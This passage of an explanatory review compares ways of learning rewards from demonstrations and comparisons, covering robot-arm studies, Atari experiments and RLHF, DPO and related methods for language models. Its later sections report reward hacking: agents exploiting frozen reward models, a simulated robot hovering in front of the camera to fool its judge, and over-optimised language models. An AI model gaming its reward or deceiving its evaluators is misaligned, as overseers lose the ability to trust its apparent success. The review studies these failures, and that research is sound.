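Neither gap makes the advice bad in practice. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the stopping rule ended the questioning close to the best point in all four environments. They also tested the order, using 100 random reward functions per environment, one demonstration and fifteen questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. They used a single demonstration because the difference became very small with more. Leaving out the demonstration made a much larger difference, especially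 in the early questions.

### What a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues measured how many questions a demonstration replaces, using simulated people with known reward weights in a driving game, a lunar lander game and a simulation of the Fetch robot. DemPref got as close to the true weights with one demonstration and ten questions as questions alone did with 30 in the driving game, 35 on the lander and 20 on the Fetch.

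More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one on the lander, but in the driving game they were better only for about the first ten questions. On the Fetch, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to good demonstrations being harder to produce on the Fetch, so that extra ones concentrate the belief in the wrong place. However, the demonstrations came from a planning program set to maximise the true reward, not from a person. The program may have planned poorly on the harder task, but the missing denominator could also have contributed, because its error grows with each added demonstration. With only eight runs per condition, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

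The team also tested a variant called *iterated correction*, which keeps the demonstration in use during the questions. The person ranks two new trajectories together with her own demonstration, and her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question, so she usually has at least one reasonable option. The variant helped most when the demonstration was poor. On the lander, ten questions with iterated correction worked about as well as twenty without it after a poor demonstration, and about as well as fifteen after a good one.

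### The studies on the Fetch

Palan and colleagues then asked fifteen people, six of whom had experience in robotics, to train a real Fetch robot in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations by steering the gripper from a keyboard, and the software used inverse reinforcement learning alone. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered fifteen questions chosen by volume removal, without iterated correction. The team picked these numbers so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well either way. Any difference between the two robots should therefore come from how real people demonstrate and answer questions.

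After each session, the software trained the robot in simulation on the learned reward. Participants then watched the real arm attempt the task three times, with the block and goal in a new arrangement. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref as a way of training a robot (p = .0201 for both).

Many participants had struggled with the controls. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab shows a demonstration by someone with extensive experience controlling robots, in which the arm moves jerkily and never quite reaches the goal. The robots trained on demonstrations alone did worse than the researchers expected, and many didn't even try to reach the goal. In several cases the software had put too much weight on avoiding the block. That did little harm in the training arrangement, but in one test arrangement the block was closer to the robot, so the robot would lose more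 reward by approaching the goal than it would gain by reaching it.

Participants did not rate DemPref as easier to use (p = .297). The software took about 45 seconds to generate each of the fifteen questions, so participants waited roughly eleven minutes in total. One participant also found it "tricky to understand" what the questions were about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests a possible remedy for this confusion. Its participants see three example trajectories that leave unclear how much one feature, such as the distance to a laptop, matters, and then answer ten questions. Each participant does this both with and without an opening explanation that names the unclear feature.

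The Fetch study supports adding questions to demonstrations. It doesn't show that people benefit from adding a demonstration to questions, because no participant trained the robot with questions alone. DemPref's evidence for that benefit comes from simulated people. The researchers also told everyone what the robot should do, so participants judged it against an assigned goal instead of their own.

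Bıyık and colleagues ran another study to compare the two ways of choosing questions, volume removal and information gain. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve answered questions about the real Fetch. For each task, each participant ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers, and then answered thirty questions. Each method had chosen half of the questions, which were asked in random order.

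People rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < .005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, although this difference was significant only in the two simulations. At the end, they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain in both simulations (p < .05). The team skipped this comparison on the Fetch, the real arm, because computing the trajectories would have taken too long, so the study didn't test whether information gain produced better behaviour there.

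### Biased demonstrations

DemPref treats a clumsy demonstration as a noisy one, and a low β_D reduces the weight of every demonstration. That works for random errors, but a systematic error shifts the belief in the same direction every time, and a low β_D only makes each shift smaller.

Suppose the keyboard makes people hold the arm too high. The software compares the person's intended objective, which favours a low arm, with a rival objective that favours a high one. The rival scores each demonstration 50 points higher. With β_D at 0.02, one demonstration raises the rival's odds to 2.7 to 1. If each answer has a 73 per cent chance of supporting the intended objective, cancelling that error takes about two answers on average. Ten demonstrations with the same error raise the odds to about 22,000 to 1, and cancelling them takes about 22 answers.

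The robot may never ask those questions. A question that separates the two objectives provides 0.16 bits at even odds, as in the table, but only about 0.00003 bits at 22,000 to 1, because the software already assigns nearly all the probability to one objective. Choosing questions by information gain will therefore favour other topics, and if the stopping rule includes any realistic penalty for asking, the session will end before the error is corrected. Reducing β_D further would prevent this, but it would also discard correct information from the demonstrations.

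The order theorem doesn't prevent this, because "information" in the theorem means a reduction in the software's uncertainty. A biased demonstration can reduce that uncertainty while moving the belief away from what the person wants. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations may not match the true reward, and cite the finding that people want a car to drive more calmly than they do. They also warn that too many demonstrations can harm DemPref, and leave how many to use for future work. For now, their practice of starting with a single demonstration seems sensible, because the person's answers to a few questions can still correct the belief it produces.

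*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives an example of a bias that affects demonstrations but not comparisons. Someone who can't reach the far side of a table will guide the arm only part of the way across in every demonstration, but can still compare two trajectories that go all the way. Mehta and Losey suggest that software could identify which kinds of feedback are biased as it learns the reward, which DemPref does not do.

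### Missing features

Preferences can correct a biased demonstration only if the reward has a feature that measures what was wrong with the demonstration. Mehta and Losey tested DemPref without such a feature. They simulated 500 people teaching a robot arm, each with different weights on three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and answered ten questions.

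When DemPref had all three features, it outperformed Mehta and Losey's own method, which trains a neural network and needs no list of features. When they removed one feature, DemPref did worse than the neural network, and it got worse with each additional answer. If a simulated person chose a trajectory because it stayed away from the ball, and DemPref had no feature for the ball, it attributed the choice to the bowl or the table.

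The people in this simulation answered according to their true reward, with only random mistakes. Their answers still led DemPref further from what they wanted, because no combination of the remaining weights could express that reward.

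## Atari games: a player demonstrates and annotators compare

The robot arm's designers had to list the features that mattered, and the method did worse when one was missing. A neural network can learn its own features from raw images. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used such a network to learn rewards for nine Atari games. An expert player demonstrated each game, and annotators compared short clips of the software's play.

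Christiano and colleagues had already trained Atari *agents* (the programs that play) from comparisons alone. But a new agent presses buttons at random, which almost never scores in some games, so the annotators have nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work. Demonstrations could help with both problems.

### How the agent learns

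The agent sees a small greyscale image of the screen. The software blacks out the score and hides the signals for a lost life or the end of a game, since these would reveal part of the objective. Training then runs as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the expert's recorded games.
2. It plays on its own, and the software cuts its play into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each.
3. An annotator looks at 500 pairs of clips and picks the better one in each, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared. The software discards the pairs that can't be compared.
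4. The reward model, here a network that takes in screen images, trains on these answers using the Bradley–Terry rule.
5. The agent trains on the expert's games again, now with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays 100,000 steps and learns to increase its predicted reward. The annotator compares some new clips, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far.

Step 6 repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million agent steps. The software picks clips at random. Christiano's method had picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but Ibarz and colleagues found that this brought no improvement.

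In the basic Atari method, the demonstrations train the agent directly and the reward model doesn't learn from them, whereas with the robot arm they shaped the software's belief about the reward. They continue to affect the agent after step 1. Throughout training, the agent incurs a penalty unless it assigns the expert's action a higher value than every other action by a set margin. When the expert's moves conflict with the learned reward, the result depends on how heavily the designers weight that penalty.

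An optional step called *automatic labels* does use the demonstrations to train the reward model. The first 500 questions contain 1,000 clips of the agent's early play. The software pairs each clip with a random clip of the expert's play and records the expert's as better, which adds 1,000 answers without extra work for the annotators. Some later methods also rank demonstrations above agent behaviour.

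The expert never made any of these choices, and some of the labels must be wrong. A random clip may show the expert walking down an empty corridor while the other clip shows the agent scoring. The labels help if the expert's clips are better on average, which depends on how well the expert plays.

### What each signal added

The demonstrations came from an expert game tester, whose play other researchers had used in an earlier project. At 15 steps per second, they amount to 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. The largest set had 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the team's estimate of 750 an hour. The team also tried sets of 3,400, 1,700 and about 1,130.

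In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. Human contractors provided the comparisons in a smaller set of runs, which did not use automatic labels. The table shows average scores with 6,800 simulated comparisons. The last column gives the same learning algorithm's scores when it learned from the demonstrations and the real game score.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and real score |
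|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

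With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Imitation also can't do much better than the person it copies, whereas the combined method outscored the expert in Pong and Enduro. (By the averages in the table it did so in Breakout too, although Ibarz and colleagues don't count that game.)

Demonstrations helped most in games where points are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, training on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q*bert, training on demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat training on 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, already made a significant difference, and half worked about as well as all of them. Similarly, one demonstration provided most of the benefit for the robot arm. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

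### Where the signals pulled apart

In Private Eye, a detective game, adding comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse. Points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, and the simulated annotator labels those pairs equal, which leaves the reward model little to learn from. The agent probably loses a fairly good imitation of the expert by optimizing a poor estimate of the reward. Automatic labels largely fixed this, and the agent trained with them outscored the one trained on the real score.

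Enduro, a racing game, had the opposite problem. The expert was mediocre, and the agent scored 1,600 without demonstrations but 1,200 with them. Extra comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations. The expert presumably wanted to overtake as many cars as possible, so the mediocre demonstrations seem to reflect a lack of skill rather than a different objective.

The team tried phasing out the imitation penalty during training. This raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent needed the expert's guidance to the end. No single schedule suited every game, because the expert was much better at some than at others. The researchers could tell from the scores how well the expert played each game, but a designer without scores would have to judge the demonstrator's skill some other way.

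In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A very effective strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces behind it. The expert never did this, and automatic labels lowered the agent's score. With these labels, a weak demonstration affects the learned reward as well as the behavior the agent copies, so phasing out imitation would not remove all of the damage.

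The human contractors' comparisons worked about as well as the simulated ones in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, even though dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit.

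### Four sources of error

When an agent scores badly, the learned reward may or may not be to blame. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes:

- The reward model doesn't fit the annotator's answers.
- The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
- The annotator makes mistakes.
- The annotator wants something other than a high score.

A simulated annotator that answers from the score should rule out the last two, so the team started with one. To check the fit, they plotted the learned reward against the real score for many stretches of play. In most games the points lay reasonably close to the straight line that perfect agreement would give, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps, so a poor fit was not usually the main problem.

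The remaining explanation is the agent's own learning, and the last column of the table supports it for several games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent given the real score reached only 4,640 points, against the expert's 33,220, so a better reward model would not have closed most of that gap.

To estimate the effect of mistakes, the team made the simulated annotator give wrong answers at various rates. The human contractors had made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their answers. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors' poor result there was therefore due partly to mistakes and partly to their dislike of deaths in the game. In Pong and Breakout, where random mistakes mattered less, the more likely explanation is that the contractors had a different objective.

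The causes are harder to separate than the list suggests. Simulated answers arrived after every round of play, while the contractors labelled clips about every six hours, or every twelve rounds. Agents trained on the contractors' labels therefore had more time to go wrong between corrections, a disadvantage not included in the four causes. Each game and schedule also had only one run with human labels, so some of the differences may be chance.

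The simulated annotator did not follow the score exactly either. Because the software hid the end of each game from the agent, the team added a penalty for the game ending to the score the annotator used, in every game except Pong. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, this penalty was too small. The agent never learned to surface, because it gained more by staying down to shoot enemies than it lost from the penalty.

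Comparisons had another weakness in Seaquest. Bringing divers to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies, but the labels didn't show how much more. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 and to a clip worth 100, and the label is the same in both cases. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person's mistakes would help to show the size of the gap, because people err less often when it is large. An annotator that never errs doesn't provide this information, so the reward model can learn the sizes only indirectly, from other clips whose value falls in between.

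### Is the score the right measure?

The experiment treats the game score as the intended objective, so the team could simulate hundreds of thousands of answers and measure success exactly. But it also treats a contractor who thinks a good player should stay alive as a source of error.

People bring this sort of judgement to any game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that a human player knows to avoid a skull or climb a ladder even when neither earns immediate points. The contractors may also have been following instructions. Ibarz and colleagues told them to judge only what they could see in the clip, and Christiano's team had earlier told its own contractors the same. Christiano's team also called a visible death "definitely bad" and, for Breakout, listed hitting the ball first. If Ibarz's contractors received similar guidance, some of their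 "different objective" came from the researchers.

A high score can also overstate how well feedback conveys an objective. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that in many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies. An agent that gets no reward and only seeks out new screens can therefore score well. Hiding the end-of-game signal removes some of this help, but dying still sends the agent back to familiar screens.

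Their competition used Minecraft instead, with tasks such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Such tasks have no score, so human judges watched pairs of agents and decided which had done better. Judges also make mistakes and may reward the wrong things, but they do judge the requested task.

Christiano and colleagues had run a similar test in Atari. Using about 1,300 of their own comparisons, they trained an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them. This would earn a low score in the game, but it was what the researchers wanted. The people giving the feedback were also the people whose intentions the agent was meant to follow.

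In the later Atari experiment, the demonstrations came from a game tester playing for another project, and the comparisons came from contractors or a program. The researchers had a third objective, a high score. When demonstrations and comparisons disagreed, the cause could be that one person was inconsistent, as in the driving study, or that different people wanted different things. The experiment can't measure how often one person's demonstrations and comparisons conflict, because nobody provided both.

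### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues tested finished reward models by taking the one from the best run of each game, freezing it, and training a new agent on it from scratch. This should have made learning easier, since the new agent wasn't exposed to the reward model's early mistakes. But in no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents whose reward model kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

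The Atari agents exploited errors in their reward models, a form of reward hacking that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls *gaming*. The other form it describes is *tampering*, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two of the exploits. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it paced back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Both agents stayed in a place that a player normally reaches just before a reward.

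Marklund's team attributes the ladder behavior to a confusion between *reward* and *value*. Value is the reward a person expects to follow from a situation. Someone comparing clips may prefer the one where the agent is nearer the key, although being near it achieves nothing in itself. The team proves that if people compare single moves from the same position purely by the value of where each move leads, the standard method learns value instead of reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

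Even a small amount of this confusion can make an agent lose points. Suppose a circuit of 100 steps includes one step with a one-point penalty, followed by a goal worth 20. Going round the circuit earns 0.19 points per step on average. Now suppose the learned reward gives the penalised step +1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. The circuit then appears to earn 0.21 per step, but standing still on the penalised step appears to earn 1 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay there, losing a point every step.

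Ibarz and colleagues found that the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, even though they had been told to judge only what happened in the clip. They may have meant to encourage the agent, but the result was what the team calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

This explanation is less convincing for the frozen reward models. These almost certainly came from simulated annotators, since only those had several runs to choose the best from. A simulated annotator just counts points and doesn't look ahead. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the problem to imprecise timing. A clip that shows the agent taking the key usually also shows it approaching, and the label doesn't indicate which moment earned the points. The reward model may then credit the approach too.

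This error is hard to notice in ordinary play because agents approach the key and then take it, so the total reward is about right. That would explain why the learned reward matched the score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. But an agent that repeatedly approaches the key without taking it collects the misplaced credit each time. The training data contained little or no behavior like this, because no earlier agent had a reason to do it.

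### What continued feedback fixes

When the reward model keeps learning, the annotator compares new clips of the agent's current behavior. If the agent starts to loop on the ladder, the annotator prefers clips in which it scores, and the predicted reward for looping falls. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in performance during this training, especially with noisy labels, but found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Christiano's team had seen the same contrast in Pong. When they gathered all the labels at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless volleys.

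The annotators in the Atari experiment were mostly simulated and always recognised a bad clip, which human annotators may not do. The contractors in Montezuma's Revenge also gave feedback throughout training. New labels help when the reward model is wrong about behaviour it has never seen, but if the annotators prefer the wrong behaviour, more labels will reinforce that preference in the model.

Later work on language models supports collecting fresh feedback but suggests that it fixes less than hoped. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how a language model trained against a fixed reward model typically improves in real quality for a while and then often declines. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether repeated rounds of new comparisons prevent this decline. Like most of the Atari runs, their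 experiment used a simulated annotator, which was a much larger reward model.

After one round, heavy training against the reward model drove the true score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive, though some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement had come by the third round. Reward models trained on the labels from every round did best. The Atari team had also kept every label, while Christiano's team had kept only the latest 3,000.

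Wolf's team also found that a language model was hard to repair once it had exploited its reward model. Restarting each round from the original model worked better than continuing from the damaged one. This may matter for the Atari method, in which a single agent trains continuously, although its temporary drops suggest that game-playing agents can sometimes recover.

Cautious initial training doesn't necessarily help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on a fixed dataset exploited a reward model more once they began learning from their own outputs. The paper attributes this to their answers becoming less varied and drifting away from the data the reward model was trained on. That explanation fits poorly with the paper's own measurements, in which the conservative models' answers were slightly closer to that data.

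Reward hacking is still common. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, most of them from the researchers involved. They argue that large modern models can make the problem worse.

Some exploits target the annotator instead of the reward model. DeepMind (2020) gives an example from Christiano's work in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to fool the person judging it by hovering between the camera and the object. More comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed the mistake.

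## Language models: written answers first, then comparisons

The Atari agents imitated an expert, then trained on a reward learned from comparisons. Developers usually train chat assistants in the same order. For a language model, a demonstration is a person's written answer to a *prompt* (the user's question or instruction). A preference is a rater's choice between two answers, usually both from the model.

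Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts from a model that has learned to predict text from the internet, and it has three stages:

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Training makes the written answers more probable. The result is a fine-tuned model, π_SFT, which assigns a probability to every possible answer.
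2. *Reward modelling.* Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices using the Bradley–Terry rule.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Training raises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from π_SFT.

Comparisons cost less to collect than written answers, and Zeng and colleagues report that models usually perform better after all three stages than after fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning only teaches the model to copy the writers, so if 80 per cent of them answer a question in a certain way, a perfectly fine-tuned model answers that way 80 per cent of the time, even if the other writers gave the better answer.

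### What the penalty does

Without a penalty, the language model could exploit errors in the reward model, as the Atari agents did when their reward models were frozen. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward model's score for answer y. The reinforcement learning stage looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log[π(y) ÷ π_SFT(y)],

where both averages are over answers drawn from π. The average logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of π from π_SFT. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Here β is the *penalty weight*, not the rationality coefficient, although the literature uses the same letter for both.

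Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two averages combine into one:

−β × average of log[π(y) ÷ (π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The products π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a set of probabilities, π\*(y). The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π is the same as π\*. The optimum is therefore

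π(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Real training only approximates this, because nobody can list every possible answer to compute Z.

The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with π_SFT as a prior over answers. The robot arm's software instead used demonstrations to update a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Suppose the doctors who write answers about medicines always mention side effects. A reward model trained on their answers could learn to reward mentioning side effects, even for medicines the doctors never wrote about. In RLHF, the doctors' answers only make the fine-tuned model likely to mention side effects. If raters prefer shorter answers, reinforcement learning can train the model to leave side effects out, and the reward contains no record that the doctors thought mentioning them mattered.

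The amount of data also matters less than it would under Bayes' rule. A thousand written answers and a million produce roughly the same π_SFT if the writers' habits are the same, so they have the same influence on the result. (Written answers do affect the reward model indirectly, since it often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and raters often compare that model's answers.)

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward r(y) = β log[π(y) ÷ π_SFT(y)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so developers can use the Bradley–Terry rule to train the language model directly on the comparisons.

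DPO doesn't always preserve the prior, however. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, π_SFT splits its probability equally between two answers, and raters prefer the first. A third answer, which no writer wrote or rater saw, has zero probability. RLHF can never produce the third answer, because it multiplies that zero by a reward factor. DPO's loss is minimized once the second answer has zero probability, so DPO allows a model that often gives the third.

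### When writers and raters disagree

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the only possible answers are one sentence and a full page. Writers give the short answer 80 per cent of the time, but raters prefer the long one 73 per cent of the time. With the rationality coefficient fixed at 1, the reward model so scores the long answer one point higher. After fine-tuning, the odds of the short answer are 4 to 1, and reinforcement learning then multiplies them by exp(−1/β).

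| Penalty weight β | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 22% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The writers' favourite wins when β is above about 0.72, and the raters' favourite wins when it is below. The people and their feedback are the same in every row. Developers introduced the penalty to keep the language model close to answers that the reward model can score reliably, but its weight also determines how far raters can overrule writers.

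The outcome also depends on how consistent the raters are. If 99 per cent of them preferred the long answer, the reward gap would be 4.6 points and the tie would occur at a β of about 3.3.

### One reward for both signals

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, propose learning a single reward from both datasets. Their method, *Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback* (AIHF), looks for the reward function R that maximises

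w₁ × (fit to the written answers) + (fit to the comparisons).

AIHF measures how well R fits the comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry log-probability. For the written answers, it takes the language model that would be optimal for R, including the penalty, and calculates the log-probability that model assigns to them. R fits the written answers well if that model would be likely to produce them. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the comparisons as a second source of evidence.

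Training alternates between the language model and the reward model. The language model first trains on the current reward, then writes an answer to a prompt that a person has also answered. The reward model's update raises the reward of the person's answer and lowers that of the language model's answer. Once the language model's answers match people's on average, these two changes cancel out. The update also raises the reward of answers that raters preferred, relative to the ones they rejected. Li and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions this process converges to a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the objective. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the reward is the best fit to the data or that it is what anyone intended.

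RLHF is the special case where w₁ is zero. The objective then excludes the written answers, so the reward depends only on the comparisons. The reward model can finish training before the language model's training starts, so the process splits into RLHF's reward modelling and reinforcement learning stages. The written answers affect the result only if the penalty is measured against a model fine-tuned on them.

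Li and colleagues give a small example of the error this can cause. Two answers are equally good, and writers have given each of them 50 times. Ten comparisons between them happen to split six to four. With a penalty weight of 1, RLHF gives the answer that won six comparisons 60 per cent of the time, because its reward model is trained only on the comparisons. If every written answer and every comparison counts equally, AIHF pools them and gives that answer 56 times in 110, or 51 per cent of the time.

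Pooling works well here because writers and raters share one reward and differ only by chance. In the sky example, they really disagree. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 1 and is measured against a model that favours neither answer. AIHF then gives the short answer (0.8 × w₁ + 0.27) ÷ (w₁ + 1) of the time, which is 67 per cent if w₁ is 3, about 53 per cent if it is 1 and 39 per cent if it is 0.3. This rate is always between the writers' 80 per cent and the raters' 27 per cent, whereas RLHF with a small penalty weight almost never gives the short answer.

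The methods also differ when writers and raters have the same preferences. If 80 per cent of each group favour the same answer, AIHF gives that answer 80 per cent of the time, while RLHF multiplies the two sets of odds and gives it 94 per cent. Li's team would count the higher figure as an error, because they judge a model by how closely it matches people's choice probabilities. But a user who wants the best answer might prefer the RLHF model, which gives it more often.

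### How well AIHF performed

Li's team first tested AIHF on Pythia models, a family of small open language models, using a public set of comparisons between replies by a larger model. The 10,000 "demonstrations" were replies that raters had preferred, so they were written by a model rather than a person and already reflected raters' judgement. The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter model, scored by a separate reward model. "Direct AIHF" is a version that needs less computation and combines DPO with the fit to the demonstrations.

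| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the number of comparisons raised RLHF's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02. This suggests that AIHF learns from the demonstrations some of what RLHF needs extra comparisons to learn. In a separate test on film reviews with 1,000 examples of each kind, AIHF's reward model scored its own language model's output much more accurately than RLHF's reward model did.

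In a larger test, the team used 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons to train a model with seven billion parameters. Its average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness rose from 59.5 per cent to 64.8 with AIHF and 63.2 with DPO. The RLHF baseline, Zephyr, scored 61.7, but its developers had trained it with DPO, so the test included no model trained with RLHF's usual reinforcement learning stage. AIHF also used a form of DPO to train the language model, because the team's hardware couldn't run the standard algorithm.

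The demonstrations improved the reward model mainly on reasoning. On a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, accuracy on reasoning questions was 77 per cent with AIHF and 69 per cent with learning from comparisons alone. Accuracy barely changed on safety questions and fell slightly on chat. The team tried three values of w₁ with Direct AIHF, and the smallest, 0.0001, gave the best average.

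Li and colleagues also trained three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. The demonstrations came from a software agent trained on the true reward, and the preferences were between worse runs from earlier in its training. For the Hopper robot, the demonstrations averaged about 3,560 points, the preferred runs 3,020 and the rejected runs 2,350. RLHF began by copying the demonstrations and then failed to improve on them. AIHF started from random behaviour and outperformed both RLHF and a DPO-like method on all three robots.

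RLHF's reward model had learned only from mediocre runs, so it had little basis for scoring better ones, whereas AIHF's reward model had also learned from the demonstrations. This is a strong case for combining demonstrations and comparisons when the comparisons cover only poor behaviour. But the same reward produced both datasets, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when demonstrators and raters want different things.

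### A reward from written answers alone

If written answers can improve a reward model, they might also be enough to train one. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues for relying more on written answers because comparisons can be very noisy and rarely satisfy the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry rule, and because privacy rules may prevent a developer from showing data to raters.

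Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. Most of the team had also worked on AIHF, and the method is essentially AIHF without the comparisons. The language model writes its own answers, and the reward model learns to score the person's answers higher than the model's.

A model trained this way keeps more of what it had learned before. In the team's example, a model starts with three equally likely answers and is trained on one demonstration of the third. Fine-tuning raises the third answer's probability to 100 per cent. The reward-based method stops earlier if the reward has an upper limit. With a limit of twice the penalty weight, the third answer gets 79 per cent and the others about 11 per cent each. Without a limit, the reward for the third answer could keep growing, and the result would be the same as with fine-tuning.

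The strongest evidence comes from a test on chat replies that raters had already compared. Li and colleagues trained models on only the preferred replies, using either fine-tuning or reward-based methods, then checked which reply in new pairs each model gave a higher probability. The fine-tuned models gave the rejected reply a higher probability. The models trained with reward-based methods gave the preferred reply a higher probability, even without rejected replies in their training data. Fine-tuning makes good answers more likely but doesn't directly make bad ones less likely. The reward-based methods also lower the probability of the model's own weaker answers.

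The gains were smaller on the standard benchmarks. A version without a separate reward model raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 59.48 to 61.03 per cent. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which also contrasts written answers with the model's own, reached 61.02 per cent.

### One person's own examples

RLHF usually learns its reward from the pooled judgements of many raters. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, try to learn what one user wants from fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, briefly fine-tunes a model on the user's examples, and the model then writes its own answers to the same prompts. DITTO assumes that the user's examples are better than anything the model writes, and that later versions of the model write better answers than earlier ones. It uses these assumptions to generate comparisons, DPO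 trains the model on them, and the cycle repeats.

Like the automatic labels in the Atari experiment, these comparisons help only if the person's examples are better, or at least suit that person better. This is more plausible for someone's own emails than for, say, an explanation of tax law.

In the main user study, sixteen people, many of them PhD students, each provided four example emails. They could start from a draft by GPT-4, a larger commercial model, and typically changed nearly half of it. They then compared emails on new topics without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8 per cent of its comparisons, and ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5 per cent. GPT-4 won 51.6 per cent when given the person's examples, 46.9 per cent with a prompt the person had written and refined, and 27.3 per cent with no guidance.

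Here the same people provided the demonstrations and the preferences, and the two largely agreed, unlike in the driving study. One likely reason is that people can revise an email until it says what they want but can't go back and change how they drove. The participants were also demonstrating on purpose, and they judged emails in the same role in which they wrote them.

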